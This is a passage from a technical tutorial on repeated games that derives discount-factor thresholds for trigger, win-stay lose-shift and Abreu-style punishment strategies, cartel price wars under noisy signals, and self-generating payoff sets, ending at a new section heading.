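δ ≥ (d−v)/(d−e).

*Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter with the same title as Osborne and Rubinstein's, proves this and notes that the fraction rises with d, so with more than two actions we must use the most profitable deviation. If the players' thresholds differ, the highest one applies.

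Debraj Ray's 2006 lecture notes, also called *Repeated Games*, apply the threat to n firms that agree on a price and share the market equally. A firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole market for one period, and the price war that follows leaves every firm with zero profit. The threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. It is the same for every agreed price between cost and the monopoly price, because a higher price raises the gain from undercutting and the loss from the price war in the same proportion.

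### Punishments that end

Permanent punishment is a drastic response to one defection, and a shorter one may be enough. The strategy *win-stay, lose-shift* punishes a defection for one period, the shortest punishment possible. A player repeats the last action after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or −1. Two players who follow this rule cooperate after (C, C) and (D, D) and defect after the other two action profiles. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) made the rule well known, under the name Pavlov, with a paper in *Nature* reporting its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

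| Current state | After (C, C) | After (D, C) | After (C, D) | After (D, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N** (both cooperate) | N | P | P | N |
| **P** (both defect) | N | P | P | N |

If player 1 defects in N, both players defect in the next period and then cooperate again. The values are v(N) = 2 and v(P) = 0 × (1−δ) + 2δ = 2δ. In N the constraint is

2 ≥ 3(1−δ) + δ × 2δ, or 2δ² − 3δ + 1 ≤ 0.

The left side factors into (2δ−1)(δ−1). Since δ−1 is negative, 2δ−1 must be at least zero, so δ ≥ 1/2. In P, a player who cooperates loses a point and causes another period of punishment. The constraint 2δ ≥ −(1−δ) + 2δ² rearranges to (1−δ)(1+2δ) ≥ 0, which always holds.

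For a punishment of two periods we need states N, P₁ and P₂. Let play move from P₁ to P₂ and then to N whatever anyone does. Working backwards from N, v(P₂) = 2δ and v(P₁) = 2δ². The constraint in N is

2 ≥ 3(1−δ) + 2δ³, or 2δ³ − 3δ + 1 ≤ 0.

This factors into (δ−1)(2δ²+2δ−1), and the positive root of the second factor is (√3−1)/2, so δ must be at least about 0.366.

Both polynomials have a root at δ = 1, as does the polynomial for any punishment that ends with a return to the original path. Under such a punishment, the payoffs from obeying and from deviating differ in only finitely many periods, so the difference between the discounted totals is a finite sum. The difference between the averages is that sum times (1−δ), which is zero at δ = 1 whatever the payoffs are, so the root gives no information about incentives. Permanent punishment has no such root, because the two payoff streams differ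 forever.

Dividing by (1−δ) leaves an inequality that we can read directly. For a punishment of k periods it is

2(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ 1.

A defection gains one point today and loses two points in each of the next k periods.

| Length of punishment | Lowest δ |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.500 |
| 2 periods | 0.366 |
| 3 periods | 0.343 |
| 4 periods | 0.336 |
| permanent | 0.333 |

Most of the benefit of a longer punishment comes from the second period, because at these discount factors a payoff three or four periods away has little weight.

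One common mistake is to forget that dividing by δ−1 reverses the inequality, which leads to the false conclusion that win-stay, lose-shift needs δ to be at most 1/2. Another is to treat the root δ = 1 as a threshold. The lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* use a game that gives each player 1 instead of 0 for mutual defection and gives a lone cooperator 0 instead of −1. A player who defects then gains one point and loses one in each period of punishment, so the condition for k periods of punishment is 1 − 2δ + δᵏ⁺¹ ≤ 0. The thresholds for two and three periods are about 0.618 and 0.544. For one period the left side is (1−δ)², whose only root is δ = 1. It is positive for every δ below 1, so a one-period punishment is never sufficient.

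Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, give the general conditions. T is the lone defector's payoff, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P is the payoff for mutual defection. Permanent punishment needs δ > (T−R)/(T−P). Win-stay, lose-shift needs δ > (T−R)/(R−P), a threshold that is below 1 exactly when 2R > T+P. The inequalities are strict because Usui and Ueda exclude ties. They solved the Bellman optimality equations for all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, in which the next action depends only on the previous period's actions. Only these two strategies and permanent defection are equilibria over a range of discount factors.

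Some published conditions do not involve δ. In *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, and win-stay, lose-shift is subgame-perfect if and only if b ≥ 2c. With discounting, the condition is δ ≥ c/(b−c). A δ below 1 can satisfy this only if b > 2c. The running game has b = 3 and c = 1, so the threshold for δ is again 1/2.

### Testing the punishment states

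An equilibrium check should include the constraints in the punishment states, even though they have held for every δ so far. They have held because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game, so a player who departs from it loses a point today, and because cooperating during a punishment never leads to a better state than defecting. The second reason depends on the transition rule, and a small change to that rule can make cooperating lead to a better state.

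Suppose we make the two-period punishment more forgiving by letting play return to N at once if anyone cooperates in P₁. The values stay the same, because nobody is supposed to cooperate there, and so does the constraint in N. But a player who cooperates in P₁ now gets −(1−δ) + 2δ = 3δ − 1, so the constraint in P₁ is

2δ² ≥ 3δ − 1, or 2δ² − 3δ + 1 ≥ 0.

This is the polynomial from win-stay, lose-shift with the inequality reversed, and for δ below 1 it requires δ ≤ 1/2. A player who cooperates in P₁ loses one point now and gains two in the next period, so a patient player cooperates to leave the punishment. The profile is an equilibrium only for δ between 0.366 and 0.5. If we let players leave permanent punishment in the same way, the constraint in P becomes 0 ≥ 3δ − 1, and the resulting profile is an equilibrium only at δ = 1/3.

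One inequality can also give both bounds by itself. Consider a deviation after which the deviator cooperates alone for one period, then defects alone for three periods as compensation, and then returns to mutual cooperation. Relative to obeying, the deviator gains 1 today, loses 3 tomorrow and gains 1 in each of the following three periods. The deviation does not pay if

1 − 3δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴ ≤ 0,

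which holds for δ between about 0.437 and 0.720. Below this range today's gain is worth more than tomorrow's loss, and above it the compensation is worth too much. More patience does not always make an incentive constraint easier to satisfy, so we have to solve the inequality rather than test it at one high δ and assume that the rest follows.

### Abreu's simple strategies

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that pure-strategy equilibria do not need a different punishment for every deviation and every date. A *path* is an infinite sequence of action profiles. A *simple strategy profile* for n players consists of n+1 paths, an initial path and one punishment path for each player. If player j alone departs from whichever path is in progress, everyone starts player j's punishment path from the beginning. If several players deviate at the same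 time, play continues along the current path.

The rule also applies to a player who is already being punished, and restarting the punishment can deter even someone who would gain today by resisting it. Let w be the value of the punishment to that player at its start, and let d be the most the player could get in its first period by deviating. The constraint is

w ≥ (1−δ)d + δw,

which simplifies to w ≥ d. The player accepts the first period, however bad it is, if the punishment as a whole is worth at least d.

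Abreu proved that every path produced by a pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium is also the path of a simple profile that is subgame-perfect. The proof in Ray's notes first uses discounting and some continuity conditions to show that each player has a worst equilibrium. Replacing what follows player j's deviations in any equilibrium with player j's worst equilibrium path makes deviating no more attractive, so the original path still passes its tests. The worst path also comes from an equilibrium, so it passes its tests for the same reason. Abreu calls the collection of worst paths an *optimal penal code*. Such a code removes the need to "make the punishment fit the crime", since the harshest credible punishment deters every deviation that a milder one would.

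In the running game, the optimal penal code is permanent mutual defection. It gives each player exactly 0, and no equilibrium can give a player less, because a player who always defects gets at least 0 in every period. Therefore, no pure-strategy equilibrium can sustain steady cooperation if δ is below 1/3. The thresholds for one and two periods of punishment are higher because those punishments are weaker than permanent defection.

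Checking a simple profile requires one inequality for every player, path and period. If each path eventually repeats, the list is finite. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, state the condition as a gain from deviating that is no larger than the loss from punishment. They use it to study pricing algorithms that learn to retaliate against price cuts, and propose penalising an algorithm whose behaviour depends on whether its rival defected.

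Their formula, as printed, also shows how easily a factor of δ can go missing. It discounts the path that the player gives up from tomorrow onward but counts the punishment as if it began today. For win-stay, lose-shift in discounted totals, the correct condition is

1 ≤ 2δ/(1−δ) − δ × 2δ/(1−δ) = 2δ.

Omitting the δ in front of the punishment term makes the right side 0, so the scheme appears to fail at every discount factor. The mistake is not visible with permanent punishment, because that punishment is worth 0 with or without the δ.

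### Different values for the punished player and the punisher

In the schemes so far, both players had the same value in each state. This is no longer true when only the deviator is punished. Suppose a player who defects must cooperate in the next period while the other player defects, after which both cooperate again. There are three states: N, P₁ to punish player 1 and P₂ to punish player 2. As in any simple profile, a lone deviation by player 1 leads to P₁ and one by player 2 leads to P₂.

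| State | Actions | Player 1's value | Player 2's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | C, C | 2 | 2 |
| **P₁** | C, D | 3δ − 1 | 3 − δ |
| **P₂** | D, C | 3 − δ | 3δ − 1 |

By symmetry it is enough to test N once and both players in P₁:

- in N, 2 ≥ 3(1−δ) + δ(3δ−1), which gives (3δ−1)(1−δ) ≥ 0 and so δ ≥ 1/3;
- player 1 in P₁ can get 0 today by refusing to cooperate, so 3δ − 1 ≥ 0 and again δ ≥ 1/3;
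- player 2 in P₁ can be lenient and cooperate, but this leads to P₂, and 3 − δ ≥ 2(1−δ) + δ(3δ−1) always holds.

One period of this punishment works at the same discount factors as permanent defection. At δ = 1/3, the punishment is worth 0 to the deviator, the lowest value possible. If we had used player 2's value in P₁ for player 1, a defection in N would have appeared to be worth 3(1−δ) + δ(3−δ) = 3 − δ². This is more than 2 for every δ, so we would have rejected the scheme.

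### Punishments that are costly to carry out

Punishing is easy in the running game because defecting is also a player's best action in the current period. Ray takes from Osborne a three-action game in which this is not so. The agreed actions pay 2 each, and the best deviation from them pays 3. The punishment pays 0 each for two periods, and any deviation from it restarts it. These are the payoffs of the two-period scheme in the running game, so the main path again needs δ ≥ 0.366. But a player who deviates from the punishment now gets 1 in that period, rather than −1 as in the running game. In the first punishment period, the test w ≥ d becomes 2δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least √2/2, or about 0.707. The second period has the same condition as the main path, because only one more bad period remains.

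In this game each player can secure a payoff of 1 in every period, and at δ = 0.707 the two-period punishment is worth exactly 1. As δ rises, the later return to a payoff of 2 has more weight, so this punishment becomes milder. A three-period punishment is harsher but is credible only if 2δ³ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.794. Ray notes that the players can therefore hold each other down to 1 at δ = 0.707 but not just above it.

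An example of Abreu's, which Ray also works through, has more to offer the players. Two firms choose low, medium or high output.

| | Firm 2: L | Firm 2: M | Firm 2: H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: L** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Firm 1: M** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **Firm 1: H** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms want to keep playing (L, L), but each firm's best deviation is M. The stage-game equilibrium is (M, M), so Friedman's threat deters this deviation only if 10 ≥ 15(1−δ) + 7δ, or δ ≥ 5/8.

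A harsher threat is for both firms to produce H for one period and then return to (L, L). Each firm loses 15 in the first period and earns 10 in every later period, so the punishment is worth −15(1−δ) + 10δ = 25δ − 15. In the main state we need 10 ≥ 15(1−δ) + δ(25δ−15), which holds for δ ≥ 1/5. During the punishment, a firm can produce L against H and earn 0 instead of losing 15. The test w ≥ d is therefore 25δ − 15 ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 3/5.

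At δ = 0.4, the scheme passes the check in the main state but fails it in the punishment state. A firm that complies with the punishment gets −5, while a firm that refuses to produce H and faces the same punishment one period later gets 0.4 × (−5) = −2. Neither firm would carry out the punishment, so the threat of it does not deter deviations.

Punishments aimed at one firm work at still lower discount factors. In one of them, the deviator produces M against H for one period and then L against M forever. This is worth −4(1−δ) + 3δ = 7δ − 4 to the deviator, which can get 0 by producing L in the first period, so δ must be at least 4/7. The later periods give the same bound. The other firm gives up 2 in the first period by producing H instead of M, but it then earns 15 per period, so it has no incentive to deviate.

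In the harshest scheme, the deviator produces L against H forever and gets 0. No credible punishment can be worse, since a firm that always produces L never gets less than 0. L is the deviator's best reply to H, so it has no incentive to deviate from the punishment. The punishing firm earns 7 but could earn 15 for one period by producing M. If it does, the firms switch roles and it gets 0 from then on. Its constraint is 7 ≥ 15(1−δ), or δ ≥ 8/15.

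| Punishment | Worth to the deviator | Lowest δ | Constraint that sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (M, M) forever | 7 | 0.625 | the main path |
| (H, H) once, then (L, L) | 25δ − 15 | 0.600 | both firms in the punishment |
| M against H once, then L against M | 7δ − 4 | 0.571 | the punished firm |
| L against H forever | 0 | 0.533 | the punishing firm |

With a punishment worth 0, the main path requires only δ ≥ 1/3. Someone who tested the main path and the punished firm but not the punisher would therefore report 1/3 instead of 8/15. In some other games, the players can hold a deviator to the lowest possible payoff only if the punishers randomise, a case that Abreu's pure-strategy results do not cover.

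## Noisy public signals and the probability of punishing, 1984 to 1990

In the previous section's schemes, the players never carry out a punishment if everyone follows the profile. This requires each player to see exactly what the others did. If players see only a noisy signal of each other's actions, bad luck can look like a defection. They still have to punish apparent defections, since otherwise real ones would also go unpunished. Punishment therefore sometimes happens even when nobody defects, which lowers the value of cooperating.

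### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels whose firms cannot see each other's outputs. They found theories such as Friedman's hard to apply to real industries, because the threats in those theories always deter cheating, so punishments are never observed. In their model, firms choose outputs privately in each period and then all see the market price, which depends on total output and an unobserved random demand shock. A low price may mean that demand was weak or that some firm produced too much. The firms agree on a restricted output and a *trigger price*. If the price falls below the trigger, they all switch to their Cournot outputs (the stage-game equilibrium when firms choose quantities) for T−1 periods, and then return to the restricted output.

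Let g be a firm's expected profit in a collusive period, c its Cournot profit, and F the probability that the price falls below the trigger while the firms collude. The discounted total V from a collusive period onward satisfies

V = g + δ(1−F)V + F[(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ⁻¹)c + δᵀV].

Solving for V and multiplying by 1−δ gives the average payoff

v = c + (1−δ)(g−c) / (1 − δ + (δ−δᵀ)F).

A firm gets its Cournot profit plus a fraction of the extra profit from colluding, and the fraction shrinks as price wars become longer or more likely. The running game's payoffs give g = 2 and c = 0. If δ = 0.9 and F = 0.1, two-period punishments reduce the average payoff from 2 to 1.71, and permanent punishment to 1.05.

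A firm that produces more than its share earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the marginal gain must equal the marginal increase in the probability of a price war multiplied by what the firm would lose in one. The output that maximises joint profit may not satisfy this condition. Green and Porter cite Porter's finding that the best cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal periods to make price wars rarer and shorter.

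In this equilibrium, "no firm ever defects from the cartel", so every firm can work out that a low price reflects only weak demand. The firms still start a price war. Each acts rationally, because Cournot output is the best reply when the others produce Cournot outputs. If the firms agreed to overlook low prices, each could overproduce in normal periods without risk, and the collusion would collapse.

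Green and Porter argued that recurring price wars could be part of how a stable cartel works. Economists had often interpreted such wars as evidence that a cartel was failing, and some had concluded that regulators need not intervene. In Green and Porter's numerical example, firms see prices weekly, F is 0.025 and T is 11. About 40 weeks of collusion are therefore followed by a ten-week price war, roughly once a year. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

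### Public signals and public strategies

In a noisy version of the running game, the players do not see each other's actions. Instead, both see a *public signal* after each period, which is either good or bad. The signal is good with probability p if both cooperated, q if only one did, and r if neither did, where p > q > r.

They also must not be able to infer those actions from their own payoffs. We can ensure this by letting a player's realised payoff depend only on the signal and the player's own action, with the numbers in the payoff table as expected values. George Mailath's 2005 slides, also titled *Repeated Games*, give the formulas. If p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and r = 0.2, a player who cooperates gets 2.75 after a good signal and −4.75 after a bad one, while a player who defects gets 8 or −2. A cooperator's average payoff is then 0.9 × 2.75 − 0.1 × 4.75 = 2 against another cooperator and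 −1 against a defector, which match the payoff table.

A strategy is *public* if it depends only on past signals, not on the player's own past actions. In an automaton for such strategies, the transition rule uses the signal instead of the action profile. A deviation therefore changes the probabilities of the possible next states instead of determining the next state.

Subgame perfection rules out few strategy profiles here, because the players never share full knowledge of the history, so the game has few proper subgames. The natural replacement is *perfect public equilibrium*, a profile of public strategies that is a Nash equilibrium after every sequence of signals. If the signal reveals the action profile exactly, perfect public equilibrium is the same as subgame-perfect equilibrium.

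The check by states still works, using the value equations and the one-shot deviation principle with expectations taken over signals. If the other players use public strategies, a player's own past actions do not help predict what the others will do next, so, as Wolitzky notes, the player always has a best reply that is a public strategy.

Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, point out that if every signal can occur after every action profile, every sequence of signals has positive probability. Any Nash equilibrium in public strategies is then a perfect public equilibrium, because the players cannot rely on threats that apply only after sequences of signals that never occur.

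### A forgiving profile

Consider a profile with the usual two states: both players cooperate in N and defect in P. From either state, a good signal leads to N and a bad signal leads to P. The value equations are

- v(N) = 2(1−δ) + δ[p·v(N) + (1−p)·v(P)]
- v(P) = δ[r·v(N) + (1−r)·v(P)]

It is easiest to solve for the difference between the values first. Write Δ for v(N) − v(P). The two brackets are then v(P) + pΔ and v(P) + rΔ, and subtracting the second equation from the first gives Δ = 2(1−δ) + δ(p−r)Δ. Hence

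Δ = 2(1−δ) / (1 − δ(p−r)).

The second equation now gives v(P) = δrΔ/(1−δ), and adding Δ gives v(N). The incentive constraints need only Δ. In either state, cooperating instead of defecting costs a player 1−δ in average payoff today. In N it raises the probability of a good signal from q to p, and in P it raises it from r to q. Players are supposed to cooperate in N and defect in P, so we need

δ(q−r)Δ ≤ 1−δ ≤ δ(p−q)Δ.

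Substituting for Δ and multiplying by 1 − δ(p−r), which is positive, turns the right-hand inequality into 2δ(p−q) ≥ 1 − δ(p−r), or

δ(3p − 2q − r) ≥ 1.

The left-hand inequality becomes 2δ(q−r) ≤ 1 − δ(p−r), or

δ(p + 2q − 3r) ≤ 1.

With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and r = 0.2, these conditions are 1.5δ ≥ 1 and 1.3δ ≤ 1, so the profile is an equilibrium only for δ between 0.667 and 0.769.

| | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
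|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference between state values, Δ** | 1.38 | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| **Cost of cooperating today** | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| **Future benefit of cooperating in N** | 0.331 | 0.329 | 0.195 |
| **Future benefit of cooperating in P** | 0.248 | 0.247 | 0.146 |
| **Result** | fails in N | passes | fails in P |

At δ = 0.9, the players are too patient to carry out the punishment. A player who cooperates alone in P raises the chance of a good signal from 0.2 to 0.5, and the faster return to mutual cooperation is worth more than the point lost today. Someone who tested only N would wrongly conclude that the profile is an equilibrium for every δ above 0.667.

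The two conditions leave a range of discount factors only if p − q > q − r, meaning that cooperation improves the signal more when the other player also cooperates. This is necessary because the same reward has to induce cooperation in N but not in P. The range may have no upper limit on δ. For example, if r is 0.4 instead of 0.2, a lone cooperator improves the signal so little that the constraint in P becomes 0.7δ ≤ 1, which always holds.

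The algebra does not depend on the assumption p > q > r, so it can be checked against two earlier results. If p = r = 1 and q = 0, the signal is good exactly when the players' actions match, so the profile is win-stay, lose-shift, and the conditions reduce to δ ≥ 1/2. If p = 1 and q = r = 0, the profile is permanent punishment, and the conditions reduce to δ ≥ 1/3.

The inequality for P is easy to reverse by mistake. *Repeated Games II* (Levin 2006) analyses the same profile with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for a lone defector. It states the correct range of discount factors, but its proof gives the condition for the punishment state as δ(q−r)Δ ≥ 1−δ, which turns the upper limit on δ into a lower one. With that error, we would accept the profile in our example for δ above 0.769, where it is not an equilibrium.

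If a profile is an equilibrium only for a range of discount factors, the players also need to know δ quite accurately. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) raises the general concern that predictions under discounting depend on common knowledge of the exact discount factor, and it studies profiles that remain equilibria at every sufficiently high δ. The forgiving profile with r = 0.2 does not meet this condition.

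### Punishing only some of the time

Permanent punishment, in which the players defect forever after the first bad signal, has the opposite problem. Even very patient players have no incentive to leave the punishment, but a bad signal eventually arrives, and patient players care mostly about what happens after it. Their average payoff, 2(1−δ)/(1−δp), therefore tends to 0 as δ approaches 1.

Wolitzky's remedy is to make the punishment uncertain. After a bad signal, the players continue to cooperate with probability φ and switch to permanent defection with probability 1−φ. Both players see the random draw that determines the outcome, so they always continue or switch together. Only the transition between states is random, and the players' actions in each state are deterministic. Random actions lead to different equations.

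P is worth 0. Writing v for the value of N, we have

v = 2(1−δ) + δ[p + (1−p)φ]v.

A player who defects gets 3 today and replaces p with q in the bracket, so the incentive constraint is

v ≥ 3(1−δ) + δ[q + (1−q)φ]v.

Subtracting the right-hand side of the constraint from the value equation leaves

δ(p−q)(1−φ)v ≥ 1−δ.

A higher φ makes cooperation last longer but weakens the deterrent. The best φ is therefore the one at which the constraint holds with equality, so that δ(1−φ)v = (1−δ)/(p−q). The value equation can be written as v = 2(1−δ) + δv − (1−p) × δ(1−φ)v. Substituting for the last factor and dividing by 1−δ gives

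v = 2 − (1−p)/(p−q).

Putting this back into the equality gives

φ = (δ(3p−2q) − 1) / (δ(3p−2q−1)).

Defecting gains one point today and makes a bad signal more likely by p−q, so deterring it requires an expected penalty of 1/(p−q) points after a bad signal. Players who always cooperate still see a bad signal with probability 1−p, so they lose (1−p)/(p−q) points per period on average. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the penalty is ten points and applies in a tenth of the periods, so cooperation is worth v = 1 instead of 2.

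The value v does not depend on the discount factor. As players become more patient, they can start the punishment less often, but each punishment hurts them more, and the two effects cancel exactly. The table uses p = 0.9 and q = 0.8.

| δ | Best φ | Expected periods of cooperation | Value with best φ | Value if every bad signal starts the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 19 | 1 | 0.69 |
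| 0.99 | 0.90 | 99 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 999 | 1 | 0.02 |

Players without a public random draw can do almost as well by punishing for a fixed time, as in Green and Porter's model. If they defect for k periods after every bad signal, the value after a bad signal is δᵏv, so δᵏ replaces φ. At δ = 0.95, fourteen periods are slightly too few to satisfy the constraint, but fifteen are enough and give a value of 0.99.

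Wolitzky shows that a player can get at most 2 − (1−p)/(p−q) in any *strongly symmetric* equilibrium, meaning one in which both players take the same action after every history. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this limit is 1.75. The forgiving profile reaches it at δ = 0.667, which is the lowest discount factor at which the profile is an equilibrium, and its constraint in N holds with equality there. At δ = 0.7, the profile gives 1.73.

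Even patient players cannot avoid the loss, because a bad signal is equally bad news about both of them and any punishment lowers their total payoff. The loss disappears if each player has a separate signal and the players can pay each other. A player whose own signal is bad pays the other 1/(p−q), where p and q are now the chances of a good signal for someone who cooperates and someone who defects. Defecting gains a player one point but raises the player's expected payment by one point. The payments cancel on average, so each player gets 2, and sufficiently patient players pay because refusing would lead to permanent defection. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed in 1994 that patient players can come close to efficiency without money if, as Levin explains, the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's.

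The analysis so far holds p and q fixed as δ rises. If δ is high because periods are short, each signal also contains less information. Wolitzky gives an example based on a 1991 paper by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, in which bad events arrive at rate b per unit of time if both players cooperate and at a higher rate m otherwise. With very short periods, cooperation is possible if the discount rate is below 2m − 3b, and the best symmetric payoff approaches 2 − b/(m−b), which is 1.5 if b = 1 and m = 3. If the events are instead good and cooperation makes them more frequent, no strongly symmetric equilibrium gives a positive payoff when periods are short enough. Almost every period then passes without an event, so the absence of one is only weak evidence of defection, and punishing after a good event would reward defection.

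### Solved probabilities that are impossible

The formula for φ produces a number for almost any p, q and δ, but the number is a probability only if it lies between 0 and 1.

| p | q | δ | Solved φ | Solved v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.53 | −2 |

In the second row, the players would have to start the punishment with probability 1.11 after a bad signal, which is impossible. Even starting it every time (φ = 0) is not quite enough to deter defection. The value of cooperating is then 1.05, so a defection gains 0.1 and loses 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.05, or about 0.095. Checking that values lie between −1 and 3 does not reveal the problem, because the solved value is 1. More patience would solve it, since φ reaches 0 at δ = 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

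A φ of 1.53 means that no punishment probability works, not that incentives are strong enough for the players to always forgive. Defection raises the chance of a bad signal only from 0.20 to 0.25, so the penalty has to be 20 points to deter it. Cooperating players would incur that penalty in a fifth of all periods and lose an average of four points per period, when cooperation yields only two. The solved value of −2 is also impossible, because a player who always defects gets at least 0. The algebra gives these results because the equality requires (1−φ)v to be positive, and it is positive when the punishment probability 1−φ and the value v are both negative.

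Starting the punishment after every bad signal is an equilibrium exactly when δ(3p−2q) ≥ 1. In the third row, 3p−2q is 0.9, so no discount factor below 1 satisfies this inequality. The solved φ is feasible under the same condition. If the inequality holds, 3p−2q exceeds 1, so the denominator of φ is positive. The numerator is then at least 0 and smaller than the denominator by 1−δ, so φ is at least 0 and less than 1.

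A sign error can hide all of this. If we substitute the value of v for a general φ into the incentive constraint, we get

δ(3p−2q) − 1 ≥ φδ(3p−2q−1).

The next step is to divide by δ(3p−2q−1), which is positive in the first two rows and negative in the third. Dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so the third row gives φ ≥ 1.53, which no probability satisfies. Someone who forgets to reverse it gets φ ≤ 1.53 and wrongly concludes that every probability works. At φ = 0.5, for example, cooperation is worth 0.69, but a defection gains 0.05 and loses only 0.016, so defecting is still profitable. If 3p−2q = 1, we cannot divide, but the inequality becomes δ − 1 ≥ 0, which fails for every δ below 1.

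### Sets of payoffs that support themselves

Green and Porter chose a type of strategy and then looked for its best version. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti worked with payoffs instead. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), they reduced the repeated game to a family of one-period games in which the players' promised future payoffs depend on the signal. They extended the method to a broad class of games, including asymmetric ones, in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990).

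Let W be a set of payoff vectors, each listing one average payoff per player. Suppose that we want to deliver a vector v today and may promise only vectors from W for tomorrow. We choose an action profile a and a promise w(y) from W for each signal y. Writing Pr(y | a) for the probability of signal y when the players choose a, we need two conditions for every player i:

- *promise keeping*: vᵢ = (1−δ)uᵢ(a) + δ Σ Pr(y | a) wᵢ(y);
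- *incentive compatibility*: vᵢ ≥ (1−δ)uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) + δ Σ Pr(y | aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) wᵢ(y) for every other action aᵢ′.

If such a choice exists, W *generates* v. A set is *self-generating* if it generates every vector it contains. The main theorem is that every payoff vector in a bounded self-generating set is the payoff of some perfect public equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the players take the action profile used to generate v and observe the signal y. Their continuation payoffs are then w(y), which is also in W, so they next take the action profile used to generate w(y), and repeat this each period. No one-shot deviation is profitable at any step.

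For an automaton, let W contain the value vectors of the states, and let the promise after a signal be the value of the state that the signal leads to. Promise keeping is then the value equation, and incentive compatibility is the set of incentive constraints. The automaton satisfies both exactly when its own actions and transitions generate each of its values from W. At δ = 0.7, the forgiving profile with p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and r = 0.2 gives W = {(1.73, 1.73), (0.55, 0.55)}.

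We can also construct an automaton from a finite self-generating set. We create one state for each vector in the set, assign it the action profile that generates the vector, and let each signal lead to the state for the vector promised after that signal. The promise-keeping conditions are a system of value equations with only one solution, so each state's value is the vector we created it for.

The check must use the automaton's own actions and transitions, because a self-generating set of values establishes only that its payoffs are equilibrium payoffs. The profile we calculated them from may not be an equilibrium. Suppose that players see each other's actions, δ is 0.9, and an automaton has one state in which both cooperate forever whatever happens and another in which both defect forever. The values are (2, 2) and (0, 0). The automaton is not an equilibrium, because defecting in the first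 state has no consequences. Yet {(2, 2), (0, 0)} is self-generating, because both vectors can be generated by punishing any defection from cooperation with permanent defection.

A set can also generate vectors outside itself. With the same two vectors and observable actions, suppose player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates today, with continuation payoffs of (2, 2) if they do and (0, 0) otherwise. This yields (3−δ, 3δ−1), and neither player gains by deviating if δ ≥ 1/3. Adding this vector to the set corresponds to adding a new initial state to the automaton. The set of all perfect public equilibrium payoffs is the largest bounded self-generating set, and algorithms for computing it rely on this fact.

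Doraszelski and Escobar (2011), in *Restricted Feedback in Long Term Relationships*, adapted self-generation to players who see only a summary of the past, such as online customers who know a seller's latest rating. An equilibrium built from an ordinary self-generating set may use the entire history of signals. Doraszelski and Escobar therefore work with lists that give a value for every state, and require the same list of promised values to apply whatever today's state is, so that earlier states cannot influence what the players do next. An automaton that passes the check is a special case in which today's list and tomorrow's are the same.

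### Why the set must be bounded

The theorem fails if promises can grow without limit. Suppose we want to give each player in the running game an average payoff of 1 while both defect forever. Defection gives each player 0 today, so promise keeping requires 1/δ from tomorrow on. The players defect again tomorrow, so we deliver 1/δ by promising 1/δ² for the day after. If the promises do not depend on the signal, neither player can gain by cooperating, so every condition holds in every period. The set of vectors (v, v), where v is any of 1, 1/δ, 1/δ², …, is therefore self-generating, yet the players receive 0 in every period.

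At δ = 0.9, the promised payoff exceeds 3 after eleven periods, which is more than any player can average in this game. Its discounted value today stays at δᵗ × 1/δᵗ = 1 however large t is, so the one-shot deviation principle no longer applies. Levin's version of the theorem omits the word "bounded", and as written it would count these payoffs as equilibrium payoffs.

### Two values are often enough

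The 1986 paper also showed that in the best symmetric equilibria of Green and Porter's model, firms use only two output levels and divide the possible prices into two sets to decide what happens next. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a blog post, quotes David Pearce's later explanation. After a period of the best equilibrium, the firms either restart it or begin the worst one. A milder punishment would have to follow a larger set of prices, which would distinguish less well between compliance and cheating.

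The 1990 paper generalised this as the *bang-bang property*. As *Bang-bang rewards* (2005) states it, any equilibrium payoff can come from an equilibrium whose promises are always extreme points of the set of equilibrium payoffs. With a public random draw, this holds because a lottery over extreme points can replace any promise between them without changing anyone's expected payoff. Permanent punishment with probability 1−φ has this form, with 0 and v as its only promises. Wolitzky notes that players may need intermediate promises if there is no public draw and the signals are discrete, as they are here.

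A public draw can also repair the forgiving profile when the players are too patient for it. Wolitzky shows that, with such a draw, raising δ never removes a payoff from the equilibrium set. If the players become more patient, they can ignore the signal with some probability and stay in the current state, which makes the future depend less on today's actions. To keep the values the same when the discount factor rises from δ to δ′, they should follow the original transition rule with probability

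δ(1−δ′) / (δ′(1−δ)).

For a rise from 0.7 to 0.9, this is 0.26. The states are still worth 1.73 and 0.55. Cooperating lowers today's payoff by 0.1, and its future benefit is 0.110 in N and 0.082 in P, so the modified profile passes both tests at a discount factor where the original fails.

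## Solving for mixing probabilities, 1986 to 2015

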